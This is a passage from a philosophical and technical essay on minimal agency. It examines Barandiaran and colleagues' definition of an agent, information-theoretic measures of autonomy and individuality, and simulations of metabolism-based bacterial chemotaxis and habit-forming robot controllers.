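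The environment clause defines the environment relative to the system. A biologist sees a spatial gradient, but since a bacterium detects only changes in concentration, Barandiaran and colleagues regard the spatial layout as irrelevant from the bacterium's point of view. As worded, though, the clause is too narrow, because it requires S to affect its environment in return, and a plant doesn't affect the sun. One repair is to count the light that falls on the leaf, which the leaf absorbs, as the plant's environment instead of the sun.

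The phrase "for a particular coupling" matters because the same system can be an agent in one interaction with its environment and not in another. A bacterium can be an agent with respect to its swimming but not with respect to the water that seeps through its membrane as it swims. Similarly, a person with a tremor is an agent when reaching for a cup but not when the hand shakes.

A more serious fault is that the adaptivity clause excludes harmful modulations, because a modulation satisfies it by helping to maintain the system. A bacterium that swam towards an attractive chemical and died of it would not count as an agent in that coupling, yet normativity requires that an agent can fail. The clause makes sense only if it applies to a type of modulation over many occasions. Chemotaxis fits that reading, since the steering raises the bacterium's exposure to sugar on average, though not at every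 turn.

Conversely, a cell can satisfy the clauses by luck. In poor water, the leaking cell whose channels open and close to an internal rhythm will outlast a cell whose channels stay open. The rhythm alters the leak and helps maintain the cell, so the cell satisfies both the modulation clause and the adaptivity clause without regulating anything. Barandiaran and colleagues can exclude this case only by relying on a footnote.

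### Regulation by the whole system

The footnote adds a requirement that Barandiaran and colleagues call implicit in the definition and difficult to spell out. The modulation must be emergent, meaning that it cannot be attributed to a subsystem in charge of regulation, a kind of central controller. This is why a subsystem with a fixed norm counts as an outside constraint, since the rest of the body has no influence on it. The agent's norms arise from the way all its processes depend on one another, so Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that only modulation involving the whole can be sensitive to those norms.

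The leaking cell shows why a fixed rule is not enough. It needs at least 4 units of nutrient, and it closes its channels when the store drops to 5. Suppose it grows until it needs 6. If a gate with a built-in setting of 5 controls the channels, the cell is already failing when the gate reacts. The setting is then as foreign to the cell as the engineer's setting was to the tank. If the channels stay open only while the cell's other reactions are running well, a larger need will make them close earlier. The cell with the rhythm fails for the same reason as the cell with the gate, because its rhythm ignores the store.

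This argument supports a weaker requirement than the one in the footnote. It counts against a subsystem with a fixed norm, but not against one that regulates on behalf of the rest and responds to the state of the whole. The bacterium, their own model agent, also steers with a subsystem, though one that its metabolism influences. A ban on every regulating subsystem would therefore threaten the bacterium's status as an agent, and perhaps that of every animal with a brain. The defensible requirement is that the state of the whole affects the regulation, but they don't say how much it must do so.

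It may also seem mysterious that a whole could regulate anything except through its parts. In his 2025 article, Barandiaran addresses this with the example of a sieve. We can predict which particles of flour will pass through from the size of the holes, and following each particle adds nothing. The structure of the sieve selects among the particles' movements. In a convection cell, the molecules themselves form the pattern that selects among their movements, and he argues that organisms work in this way too, with far more structure. He accepts that the whole is no different from all its constituents and their relations. The example therefore supports a claim about explanation, that we can't leave the organisation out. A reductionist who thinks that the parts do all the causing could agree with that.

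Jerking a hand back from a hot stove is an obvious test, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave this kind of case open. A circuit through the spinal cord pulls the hand away. The body maintains the circuit, the movement changes the contact between skin and stove, and that change protects the tissue, so all five clauses seem to hold. But the footnote rules the movement out if the circuit would do the same whatever state the rest of the person was in.

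Barandiaran quotes a passage from the philosopher Denis Walsh that suggests a way to sort such cases. When background conditions change, a mechanism's effect changes, whereas a goal-directed system keeps its goal and changes its means. A bacterium that meets worsening conditions reorients and tries another direction. A pure reflex has only one movement available, even if that movement takes the hand towards something hotter. Human reflexes are probably less pure, since a cook can often hold on to a hot dish long enough to put it down. If so, withdrawing the hand is an action to some degree. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that normativity can be stronger or weaker, but their definition gives only a yes-or-no answer.

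The whole-system requirement also means that two bacteria could swim identically but differ in whether they count as agents. If a bacterium's steering ignored its metabolism, as biologists long assumed was true of bacteria generally, it would follow a fixed norm. An observer might not notice this until the cell had eaten enough and still swam toward sugar.

### Whether an agent has to be alive

None of the five clauses mentions chemistry, and theorists with otherwise similar views disagree about whether one should. Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, whose work Barandiaran and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their own, hold that minimal autonomous agents are chemical systems that actively constrain their boundary conditions to maintain themselves. For example, a cell pumps ions against a chemical gradient to control its internal ion concentrations. Christensen and Hooker define agents as entities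 that engage in "normatively constrained, goal-directed, interaction with their environment". That wording does not exclude non-living agents, but according to Barandiaran and colleagues, both pairs of theorists confine autonomy to metabolism or biological organisation.

It makes sense to tie agency to chemistry. A cell channels energy into work, and some of that work rebuilds the structures that do the channelling, so it is clear what would run down if the work stopped, and why. The further the idea of autonomy moves from chemistry, the harder it is to check whether anything is at risk.

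Barandiaran and colleagues accept that risk and allow autonomy outside chemistry, for instance in sensorimotor loops, where movement changes what the senses pick up, which in turn shapes the next movement. A network of such loops, or of habits built from them, has sensorimotor autonomy when the loops or habits sustain one another.

Suppose a woman runs every morning. The run makes her tired enough to go to bed early, the early night gets her up in time, and getting up in time makes the run possible. Each habit weakens without practice, and she keeps practising each one because of the others. If an injury stops the running, the early nights and early mornings may stop too. These habits satisfy the closure clause in much the same way as the protocell's three reactions. They also have a norm of their own, because a fortnight of late parties would threaten the routine even if it did her health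 no harm. When she turns down an invitation, she changes her dealings with other people in a way that preserves the routine.

A smoker's routine can be equally self-sustaining while it damages the body, which is why Barandiaran and colleagues deny that survival is the only source of norms. Norms may also come from the need to keep up habits, stay coherent or remain psychologically stable. In 2009 they called this an almost unexplored avenue of research, and researchers have since studied it with software models of habits.

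The runner example does not show that a lifeless system could be an agent, because her living body supplies the energy for the routine and her nervous system changes with practice. But under the definition, her body is a background condition of the habit network, as sunlight is for a plant, because the routine depends on the body and the body would survive without the routine. The definition doesn't require a background condition to be alive. Someone on Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno's side could answer that habits fade only because living tissue changes, so their precariousness comes from metabolism. That is plausible for every habit anyone has observed in nature, but it doesn't show that no other material could behave in the same way.

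Barandiaran's 2025 article also leaves room for agency without metabolism. He finds the selective organisation that underlies agency in ant colonies and brain dynamics as well as in metabolism. But he also describes genuine agents as organisations that produce and sustain themselves far from equilibrium, which means that they last only while matter and energy flow through them. This is a physical requirement, not a biological one. He declines to take robots as a starting point, because they need people to design them and keep them in existence. Barandiaran and colleagues had already argued, similarly, that an artificial system should not serve as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, for example by optimising a function somebody else has fixed. Language models acquire their abilities through optimisation of roughly this kind.

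An intermediate position keeps the link with metabolism but lets an agent's boundary differ from that of any living body. Mann (2024) argues for it in *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart*, using the honey bee. A hive has one fertile queen, some 20,000 to 40,000 functionally sterile workers and a few hundred drones, and some biologists and philosophers regard the whole hive as an organism. If they are right, and a part of an organism can't fully be an organism too, then a single honey bee hardly counts as one. Yet its body is much like that of the blue-banded bee, which lives alone and is plainly an organism. Mann defines an organism as a metabolic whole, held together by a centred network of reactions, so each honey bee still qualifies.

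In Mann's account, by contrast, an agent is the whole that the control processes of its parts ultimately serve to maintain, and these processes may extend beyond one metabolism. She still defines control processes by how they help metabolism, so her argument doesn't support agents without life. It does suggest that an agent's limits may differ from an organism's. Mann expects to find one main agent in each case, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues expect several autonomous organisations to overlap in the same material.

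### People with tools, and groups

In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) applies the three conditions to systems that contain living people but are not alive as wholes, such as a person using a device to solve a problem. Following the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, she treats the person and the device as a single cognitive system when each continuously affects what the other does next. She holds that this combined system sets its own boundary, is the source of its activity, and pursues something of value that originates within it. She grants that the person does whatever is needed to meet each condition, but thinks it makes no difference where in the system this happens.

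Under the generative definition, continuous mutual influence is only coupling, which a gliding bird also has with the wind. If coupling were enough to make one system out of two, no agent would have an environment. The closure clause requires dependence. Someone who borrows a calculator for an hour doesn't depend on it in the relevant sense, nor does it depend on the borrower. The case is different for someone who has found her way around by phone for ten years. The phone stops working unless she charges it, and her habits of getting about would break down without it. At the level of habits, the pair has some claim to closure, though Tomczyk argues from mutual influence instead.

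She also uses Fred Cummins's argument about a kitten warmed by its mother. If an observer treats the cat family as one system, the source of the warmth lies inside it, and Cummins concludes that all three conditions hold. Read literally, the closure clause allows this. Each cat's processes sustain one another, and the mother's also help to sustain the kitten's, so every process in the family depends on at least one other and enables at least one other. The commentary by Barandiaran and colleagues is stricter. By the rule that puts the sun outside the plant, the mother belongs to the kitten's environment, since her metabolism would continue without the kitten. Cummins's example shows that the clause should require mutual dependence across the whole network, but it doesn't show that an observer may draw the boundary at will.

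Groups have a better claim, because the activities of their members often sustain one another. John Mingers objects that a group does not produce the people in it, who can leave or belong to several groups at once. The social theorist Niklas Luhmann had tried to avoid such difficulties by treating acts of communication as the components, each giving rise to the next. Mingers replies that Luhmann never explains how these acts arise from the interactions of people.

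Mingers's objection about members is strong against the claim that groups are autopoietic, but weaker against the 2009 definition, under which processes need only enable one another. A choir's rehearsals make its concerts possible, the concerts bring in money and new singers, and these keep the rehearsals going. The whole-system requirement is harder for the choir to meet. If the treasurer raises ticket prices whenever the bank balance falls below a fixed sum, a subsystem with a fixed norm is regulating the choir. If the members instead argue about the price based on how the choir is doing, the case for a group agent is stronger.

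Tomczyk concludes that people with devices and some groups can be agents, and that their living parts are directly responsible for meeting the asymmetry and normativity conditions. Her cases are therefore evidence about where an agent's boundary can lie, but they don't settle whether something with no living parts could be an agent. She doesn't rule this out, but thinks such a system would need considerable freedom to produce and maintain itself beyond what its designers had specified.

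### What Barandiaran and colleagues left unfinished

Barandiaran and colleagues say their definition is incomplete. They want a principled account of interactional asymmetry that doesn't leave the modeller to decide what counts as a constraint. One alternative they mention is to compare the complexity of the mechanism that generates the behaviour with the complexity of the coupling, but they suspect that progress will require connecting asymmetry with normative regulation. That would suit the definition, in which modulation and adaptivity already work together, though it would make asymmetry even harder to test on its own.

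Another gap concerns tools and niche construction, the activity by which organisms change their surroundings in ways that later affect them. A beaver's dam leaks and rots unless the beaver repairs it, and the beaver relies on the pond behind the dam. By the closure clause, the upkeep of the dam seems to belong to the system, so part of the agent would lie outside the beaver's body. A hammer would be easier to place, since it lasts for years without upkeep. Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether features of the environment that repeatedly depend on the agent should count as part of it, and what status tools have, but they offer no answer.

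The deepest open question is how a system can be sensitive to its own norms when those norms arise from dependencies spread across the whole system. No single part of a bacterium detects that the cell is close to failing. At most, some part responds to a sign of it, such as a shortage of energy, and a sign can stop matching what it indicates, as the gate's setting of 5 did when the cell grew. If responding to a reliable sign is enough, an engineer's tank with good sensors comes closer to having what the cell has, and differs only in where its norm came from. If it isn't enough, we still need an explanation of what more the bacterium does.

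Barandiaran and colleagues also argue that a finished definition should let an investigator start from a physical system, or from a simulation whose variables don't indicate what they stand for, and identify the boundary between system and environment, the norms the system has to satisfy, and whether it is operating as an agent. This should be almost automatic and require no further interpretation. They suggest mathematical measures of closure for individuality, some measure of stability for norms, and a measure of emergent constraints or of differences in complexity for asymmetry.

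## Formal analysis: can the conditions be measured without an observer's choices?

Barandiaran and colleagues concede that their formula for interactional asymmetry often leaves the modeller to choose which quantities are variables and which are parameters.

The leaking cell shows how much depends on this choice. One modeller treats the openness of its channels, p, as a parameter that the cell changes by a separate rule, and that rule is the asymmetry. A second modeller points out that channels take time to open and close, and gives p an equation as well:

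dS/dt = p(E − S)

dp/dt = r(h(S) − p)

h(S) is the openness the channels move towards when the store is at S, and r sets how fast they get there. If r is large, the two models predict almost the same leak. But the second modeller counts p as part of the cell's state, so the model contains only a system and an environment that influence each other, with no third equation to set the cell apart.

The absence of E from the equation for p is not enough to establish an asymmetry. The water affects the channels only through the store, but the weather also affects the middle of a stone only through its outer layers. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that the diver's cliff edge cannot be rewritten as a variable because it is a non-holonomic constraint, one that cannot be integrated into an ordinary relation between variables. The cell's channels can be rewritten this way, since an ordinary number describes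 how open they are.

### The argument that agency depends on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this worry to every condition. They draw four properties of an agent from the 2009 definition and from later work by Moreno: it has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The 2009 definition treats the last two together, under normativity. They argue that whether a system is an agent depends on the reference frame an observer adopts, which is a set of four commitments, one for each property.

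To measure individuality, an observer has to choose a boundary between the agent and its world. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or of the world, depending on the activity. Software offers even more options. If a learning program is built on a neural network, an observer can count the whole network and its random-number generator as the agent, or only the last few layers. Nan Jiang showed that the program's optimal policy, its best rule for choosing actions, can depend on this choice. A scaffolded agent raises the same problem.

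To identify the source of an action, an observer has to choose which causal variables to consider. A bird flapping its wings is the source of its flight, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall. Zachary Kenton and colleagues devised a method for finding agents in a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which, and they state that the result depends on the variables in the model. For instance, a model of a gliding bird that includes the angle of its wings would show the bird steering, but a model with only its position and the wind would not.

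Goals are harder still, because an observer can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could be described as having that goal. Researchers who try to infer a program's rewards from its behaviour face a mathematical version of this problem. If every outcome has a reward of zero, no action is better than any other, so the zero reward fits whatever the program does. Researchers therefore need a further principle for choosing among the possible rewards, such as a preference for simple explanations. Abel and colleagues conclude that only an extra commitment of this kind can separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

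To measure adaptivity, an observer must choose which changes in behaviour count. A program with a fixed rule linking inputs to actions looks adaptive because its output changes whenever its input does, but it also looks rigid because the rule never changes. The mathematician Lotfi Zadeh remarked in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

Abel and colleagues claim that measuring agency always requires a frame, that attributing agency depends on one, and that agency itself does too. The third claim does not follow from the first. A thermometer reads 20 in Celsius or 68 in Fahrenheit, but the room is equally warm either way. Inferring that a property is relative because its measurement is relative is sometimes valid. A train passenger's speed is zero relative to the carriage and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and physicists conclude that speed itself is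 relative because nothing about the passenger or the train makes one frame the correct one. Abel and colleagues would need to show the same for agency. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also say it is unclear which principles for choosing frames are defensible, and they recommend research comparing them. If one principle proved better than the rest, the choice would no longer be arbitrary. They acknowledge that they have neither a rigorous definition of a frame nor a formal proof.

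The four cases also differ in what the observer chooses. With the stick, the observer chooses which object to assess. The person and the person-with-stick are different systems, so one can be an agent and the other not without contradiction. Abel and colleagues anticipate this and answer that their case doesn't rest on individuality alone. With adaptivity, the observer chooses the meaning of a word. Whether a whale is a fish also depends on what "fish" means, but the whale's anatomy doesn't.

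The argument about causal variables is stronger. A model of a bird that omits the wing angle is a poor one, but the two models of the leaking cell leave nothing out, and only one of them has an asymmetry.

The argument about goals depends on what evidence the observer may use. Abel and colleagues ask about an "input-output system", and an observer who has only inputs and outputs can't exclude the zero reward. But they also say that behaviour underdetermines rewards "without intervention", so an observer who may interfere with the system is better placed. The 2009 definition also relies on more than outputs. The broken thermostat has no norm of 20° because a room at 25° doesn't threaten the device's existence. So the argument succeeds against attempts to infer norms from behaviour alone, which Barandiaran and colleagues don't try to do.

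### How much interdependence settles

Enactivists reply that processes which depend on one another mark out a system whether or not anyone is looking. Barandiaran and colleagues call this an objective criterion, and it settles the examples above. A stick lasts just as well when nobody holds it, so it isn't part of the person. None of the boundaries the observer could choose for the learning program meets the criterion, because no part of the program would run down if the others stopped.

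The investigator still has to choose how finely to divide the processes. The protocell's three reactions form a loop when recorded separately, but if the whole cell is treated as one process, "metabolism", that process has no other to depend on and the closure clause can't apply. Lumping the reactions together only hides the loop, as ignoring the membrane would. The time scale matters more. A person's gut bacteria would soon die without the person, who would live for years without them, though perhaps in worse health. Whether the person's processes "run down" without the bacteria depends on how long the investigator waits and how much decline counts, and the definition specifies neither.

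Several boundaries can also be real at once, since an organ, a body and a network of habits may each form a loop. McGann observes that the individuality condition does not prohibit overlapping individuals. An observer who picks one of them chooses which system to ask about, but the answer still depends on the system.

The reply works well for individuality, except in borderline cases. It also extends to norms, because a network's own dependencies determine what would destroy it. It does little for asymmetry, because both modellers can agree on the cell's boundary and its minimum of 4 units and still disagree about p.

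### Measuring autonomy

If conceptual argument can't settle where asymmetry lies, a number might. Several proposals use information theory, in which the entropy of a quantity X measures in bits how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a coin with two heads has 0. Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. The conditional version, I(X;Y|Z), is the further reduction that Y brings when Z is already known:

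I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues, in a Santa Fe Institute working paper that became *Autonomy* (2008), used this quantity for what they called a tentative measure of autonomy. Write S for the system's state now, S′ for its next state and E for the environment. The measure is then

A = I(S′;S|E)

The measure is high when the system's present state helps predict its next one, even for someone who already knows what the environment did. In the full version, E stands for the environment's whole history. The proposal assumes the division between system and environment, so it can't help measure individuality.

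A system with one bit of memory shows what A measures. Its memory, S, is 0 or 1, and at each step a fair coin decides the input E from the environment. The example uses a large batch of such systems, half starting at 0 and half at 1.

- Copying: S′ = E. Anyone who knows the input knows the next state, so H(S′|E) = 0. The memory has nothing left to explain, and A = 0 bits.
- Combining: S′ = S xor E, which is 1 when exactly one of S and E is 1. Knowing only the input leaves the next state a coin toss, so H(S′|E) = 1. Knowing the memory too removes all doubt, so A = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.
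- A latch: S′ = S, whatever the input. The input again says nothing about the next state and the memory says everything, so A = 1 bit.

The zero for copying seems right, since the environment fully determines what that system does. But the latch, which does nothing, gets the same score as the system whose response to every input depends on its own state. A detects state carried over from one step to the next. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009) also reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

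No score of this kind could detect a norm. Suppose that 1 means a cell is intact and 0 means it has fallen apart. Swapping the labels doesn't change A, because mutual information depends only on how well states predict one another. A norm, however, makes one of the two states a failure. A cell that regulated itself perfectly, returning to 1 at every step whatever the input, would score 0, the same as the copier, because its next state would have no uncertainty. Ay and colleagues proposed a measure of autonomy, not of normativity, so this isn't a flaw in their measure, but a high score is no evidence that a system meets the normativity condition.

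The scores also depend on the analyst's choices. A record of one latch that always sits at 1 has no uncertainty and scores 0 bits, so the latch's score of 1 bit comes from the decision to study a mixed batch. The combining system's score depends on the length of the record. An analyst who knows the system's starting state and every input since can work out S exactly, and then A is 0.

A worse problem appears when system and environment are correlated. Suppose a latch and a lamp on the wall are always both on or both off, and neither ever changes. The lamp already reveals the latch's next state, so A = 0. Ay and colleagues recognise that their measure works well only when the system can't influence its environment. If the system has full control, they advise neglecting the environment, which gives a different formula:

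A* = I(S′;S)

The latch scores 1 bit by this formula. So the score is 1 bit if the latch sets the lamp and 0 if the lamp sets the latch, although the recorded states are identical in both cases. To choose the right formula, the investigator must already know which controls the other, but that is the interactional asymmetry the formula was meant to detect.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed a related measure in 2007, using Granger causality. One series of measurements Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. Seth applied this to the system's effect on itself. An analyst predicts the system's next state twice, once from the environment's past alone and once from the environment's past together with the system's own, and compares the errors:

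G = ln(error variance without the system's own past / error variance with it)

Suppose a system follows S′ = 0.6S + E + noise, where the input E and the noise vary independently at each step, each with a variance of 1. An analyst who uses the system's own past along with the input can predict everything except the noise, so the error variance is 1. An analyst who uses only the latest input has an error variance of 2.125, so G = ln 2.125, about 0.75. Using all earlier inputs as well lets the analyst partly reconstruct S, which lowers the error variance to about 1.56 and G to about 0.45. The system is the same in both cases, and G differs only because the analyst used a longer record of the environment.

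When all the quantities are normally distributed, G is twice the conditional mutual information, computed with natural logarithms. In that case, Seth's proposal is the first measure on a different scale, and it also cannot detect norms. Barandiaran and colleagues, who cite Seth, had already rejected statistical influence as a criterion of asymmetry because of the cliff diver example.

### Searching for the boundary

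Ay and colleagues started from a given boundary, but Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, try to find the boundary. They imagine visitors to an exoplanet who want to identify its living individuals without knowing what life there looks like. The visitors would record many quantities over time, divide them provisionally into system and environment, and keep only the divisions in which the system carries information from its past into its future. On this account, individuality comes in degrees, and one individual may contain others, as a body contains cells.

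Their method rests on an identity. The information that system and environment together carry about the system's next state splits up in two ways:

I(S,E;S′) = A* + nC = A + I(S′;E)

The new term, nC = I(S′;E|S), stands for non-closure. It is the information that flows in from the environment and that the system's own state did not already predict. On the left, the analyst credits the system with everything its own state predicts, and on the right, the analyst gives the environment that privilege. The one-bit systems, with the lamp added, come out as follows (all values in bits):

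| System | A* | nC | A | I(S′;E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Combines input and memory | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Latch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Latch with a matching lamp | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the combining system, neither the memory nor the input alone predicts anything, and A and A* differ on which of the two to credit for the prediction. Krakauer and colleagues call such cases complementary or synergistic, and they refer to attempts to divide the information more finely, separating what is shared from what each side contributes alone.

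To find a boundary, the analyst adds variables to the system one at a time and checks whether autonomy rises and non-closure falls. Both tests are necessary because Krakauer and colleagues prove that neither A nor A* can fall as the system grows. Two latches in different cities, treated as one system, have an A* of 2 bits instead of 1, so autonomy alone would favour joining them. Non-closure stays at 0 when the second latch is added, so the combined test gives no reason to include it.

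But a single latch scores as well as any one-bit system can, with an A* of 1 and an nC of 0, and an unchanging stone would do well for the same reason. A bacterium in patchy water may look worse because its next state depends on sugar that it could not have predicted, and Krakauer and colleagues take high non-closure as a sign that the analyst has picked the wrong unit. But by the 2009 definition, dependence on outside supplies is part of what gives a bacterium its norms. Krakauer and colleagues partly recognise the difficulty, saying that an individual also needs some self-preserving or error-correcting ability and that this helps to distinguish the biological from the merely physical, but none of their formulas includes it. They accept that their approach is too general to give any account of mechanism.

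Krakauer and colleagues' method still depends on the observer, who chooses which quantities to record and at what time scale. Over very short or very long intervals, the regularities may not appear. They hope that the search will provide evidence for some choices over others, which is reasonable, since a division that yields nothing predictable can be dropped.

A successor, *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026), studies cellular automata, whose patterns have no membranes to mark their edges. It replaces probabilities with algorithmic information, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Two exact copies of a pattern have the same content, so their content alone can't show that they are two individuals. The paper therefore proposes disturbing the patterns and measuring what information they share under the disturbance. An investigator could settle which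 formula applies to the latch and the lamp by flipping the latch and watching whether the lamp follows. The method also handles one of its arbitrary settings, a parameter *k*, well. Individuals appear, split and merge as the analyst varies *k*, and the range of *k* over which a split persists serves as a graded measure of individuality. A boundary that persists across many values of *k* depends less on the analyst's choice of any one value.

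### Agency as a feature of situations

All these measures assume that agency, if it exists, belongs to a single system. McGann questions this from within the enactive approach. He accepts that there are individual agents, but because the 2009 definition describes agency as modulation of a coupling, he locates agency in the situation that contains agent and environment. He locates norms there too. A tailor cutting cloth, for example, succeeds or fails by standards that depend on the garment, the fabric, her trade and the fashions of the coming months, and these standards aren't entirely in her head.

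His best evidence comes from the psychologist Roger Barker, who set up a research station in a small American town in the 1940s to observe everyday life. Only about half of the behaviour was a response to what somebody else had just done, though Barker's team had expected most of it to be. Some aspects of children's behaviour were easier to predict from the places they were in, such as drugstores, arithmetic classes and basketball games, than from the individual child's tendencies.

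That finding also bears on the formal measures. If the setting predicts what a child will do, her own past adds little to the prediction, and A is low. In an arithmetic class she may be sitting still because she knows the rules and is keeping to them, which is regulation by a norm she has internalised, yet she would score as low as a child strapped to the chair. McGann draws a different conclusion, that an asymmetry need not favour only one side. A school might act through its pupils' behaviour without making them any less the agents of what they do, though he offers institutional agency only as a speculation.

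McGann also faces the objection that his account reduces agency to a convenient way of talking. He grants that an observer's interests affect which description she gives, and that several may fit. But the norms in a situation have a structure, and over a given period they limit which descriptions make sense. His account therefore makes agency less relative than Abel and colleagues' does.

*Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) draws on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, not a property of an individual, and that it is inseparable from accountability. In some languages, speakers mark the boy in "the boy threw the rock" differently from the boy in "the boy fell", which gives anthropologists observable clues to whom speakers regard as an agent. The paper takes two dimensions of agency from the anthropologists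 Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility covers controlling behaviour, designing it for a purpose and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame, having a right to act and having a duty to act.

They check six definitions of an agent from the mid-1990s against this list, including those of Russell and Norvig and of Franklin and Graesser. All six include control, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes any accountability. They also see a commercial motive in talk of AI systems with "increasing agency", since it could shift blame from companies to the systems they build.

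Their account helps with the question of who is responsible for what happens, which the 2009 conditions don't address. Walking, driving and sitting behind the wheel of a self-driving car differ in how much the person controls and in who must answer for an accident, which studying metabolism wouldn't settle. People disagree about whom to treat as an agent, but they also disagree about whether viruses are alive, and disagreement alone doesn't show that there is no right answer. An account based on attribution has trouble with bacteria, which swam towards sugar long before there were people to treat them as agents. It also needs people to do the attributing, which brings back the regress that Barandiaran and colleagues used against borrowed identities. One could answer that people make agents of one another, in a circle with no first member. That may work for human members of a society, but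 it doesn't explain how bacteria could be agents.

In 2008, Marieke Rohde, who co-wrote the 2009 definition, and John Stewart distinguished two kinds of autonomy. Ascribed autonomy is an observer's judgement about a system based on its behaviour, while genuine autonomy depends on how the system is organised. Timaite and Castelle study ascription and deny that there is anything further to find. Abel and colleagues show how much freedom an observer has when behaviour is the only evidence.

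Analysts who calculate the formal measures from a record of states alone are ascribing the conditions to the system. The leaking cell and the engineer's tank can produce the same record of store levels and valve settings, in which case A, A*, nC and G are the same for both. Unlike the tank, the cell breaks down when its store falls below 4 units, but an experimenter can see this only by blocking the supply and waiting. She has to decide how long to wait, but she does not decide whether the cell breaks down.

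## Computer simulation: artificial systems built to meet the conditions

With a simulated cell, an experimenter can cut off the supplies and see the result in seconds, read every quantity inside the cell, and run it again with one thing changed. Researchers have built simulations to apply the 2009 definition, first of bacteria and then of robots that have no metabolism. The difficulty is that somebody writes a simulation's rules, including those for how things in it decay.

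### Swimming that depends on metabolism

*E. coli* swims in straight runs separated by tumbles, which turn it in a more or less random new direction. It moves towards or away from chemicals, a behaviour called chemotaxis, by changing how often it tumbles. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) distinguishes three ways a cell could control this. In metabolism-independent chemotaxis, sensors in the membrane respond to a chemical and a dedicated pathway carries the signal to the flagella. The metabolism built this machinery, but its current state does not affect how the machinery works. In metabolism-dependent chemotaxis, the metabolism influences the pathway while it operates. In metabolism-based chemotaxis, the metabolism acts on the flagella directly, without sensors or a pathway.

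Most biologists adopted the first view after Julius Adler's 1969 experiments. Adler found that *E. coli* ignored some chemicals it could feed on and swam towards others it could not use. Glycerol was one of the foods it ignored, but a later group saw *E. coli* swim towards glycerol at similar concentrations. In another species, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of one attractant removes only the attraction to that chemical.

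Egbert and colleagues modelled the third possibility because it is the simplest. Their simulated bacterium runs on one reaction, which stands in for a whole metabolism. A catalyst uses an energy-rich resource to turn a material resource into more catalyst. The catalyst also degrades, so its amount falls when resources run short. The chance of tumbling is proportional to the amount of catalyst, and this is the only link between the chemistry and the movement. A well-fed bacterium tumbles so often that it hardly moves from its place, while a hungry one runs further between tumbles and wanders at random until it reaches better conditions.

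They spread 100 of these bacteria evenly over a square 200 units wide and varied the surroundings:

- With both resources concentrated in one place, the bacteria gathered there.
- With a second, equally usable pair of resources spread over the whole square at half the peak concentration of the first, the bacteria largely stayed where they were. They had enough already.
- With one pair of resources in the upper right corner and another in the lower right, the bacteria gathered in both. Halfway through the run, the experimenters added a chemical that made one pair unusable. The bacteria left that corner and went on gathering in the other.
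- With food everywhere and a toxin concentrated in one area, the bacteria moved away from the toxin.
- With a resource that they could use only after picking up a certain compound, the bacteria were indifferent to it until their wandering took them through the strip where the compound was. After that it attracted them.
- With the two resources increasing in different directions and a toxin as well, the bacteria did not collect where either resource was most plentiful. They collected where the combination let the reaction keep going.

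The third experiment bears most directly on normativity. The modelled bacterium leaves the spoiled corner because its own reaction has slowed, so the same standard governs its swimming and its survival. A bacterium with fixed sensors would have stayed and starved, because the food there would still have excited its sensors and it would have been doing well by their standard. In the fifth experiment, the same chemical is worth approaching for one bacterium but not for its neighbour, depending on what each has taken in before. Egbert (2023), in *Adaptation from interactions between metabolism and behaviour*, calls such behaviour self-sensitive and gives an example of the rule it makes possible: if I am healthy now, "keep doing the same as I have been doing".

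The model does less well on individuality. The program assumes the membrane and assigns each bacterium a position, so the programmer sets the boundary. Egbert and colleagues also report that the swimming doesn't strictly require self-production and that a simpler reaction could have reproduced much of it, so the movements alone don't prove that a metabolism is self-sustaining. They chose the model's constants by hand, partly so that the phenomena would appear, which is acceptable in what they call a proof of concept. The model shows that a minimal metabolism could steer a cell, but not whether any real cell works this way.

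Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared simple models of control by metabolism and control by outside chemicals, and found situations in which each, on its own, fails to prolong survival. This could happen because a cell that responds only to its metabolism can't avoid a poison until the poison has begun to harm it, and one that responds only to outside chemicals can't detect that it no longer needs them. *E. coli* and another species appear to use both mechanisms at once, and in Egbert's model a simple switch between them was enough to combine them effectively. This supports the weaker version of the whole-system requirement, under which a bacterium with a specialised sensor can still qualify, provided that the state of the rest of the cell helps determine when the sensor controls its behaviour.

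### Habits as paths through sensor and motor states

The bacteria are models of living things, so they provide little evidence about whether something without a metabolism could meet the conditions. To study that question, researchers turned to sensorimotor autonomy, the kind found in self-sustaining habits. In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) built a robot controller based on this idea, which they call the iterant deformable sensorimotor medium. They compare it to a field of grass where walkers wear a trail, the trail attracts more walkers, and the grass grows back where nobody walks. In the model, the trails are paths through the robot's sensorimotor states. For a robot with one light sensor and one motor, two numbers describe its state at any moment, so its behavior traces a line on a two-dimensional chart.

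The controller works in four steps:

1. At points along the line it stores a node, which is a record of the state, of how sensors and motors were changing at that moment, and of a weight that starts at 0. It adds nodes only where there are few already.
2. Ten time units later the node begins to influence the motors. Whenever the robot's state is close to the node, the motors tend to change as they did when the controller recorded it.
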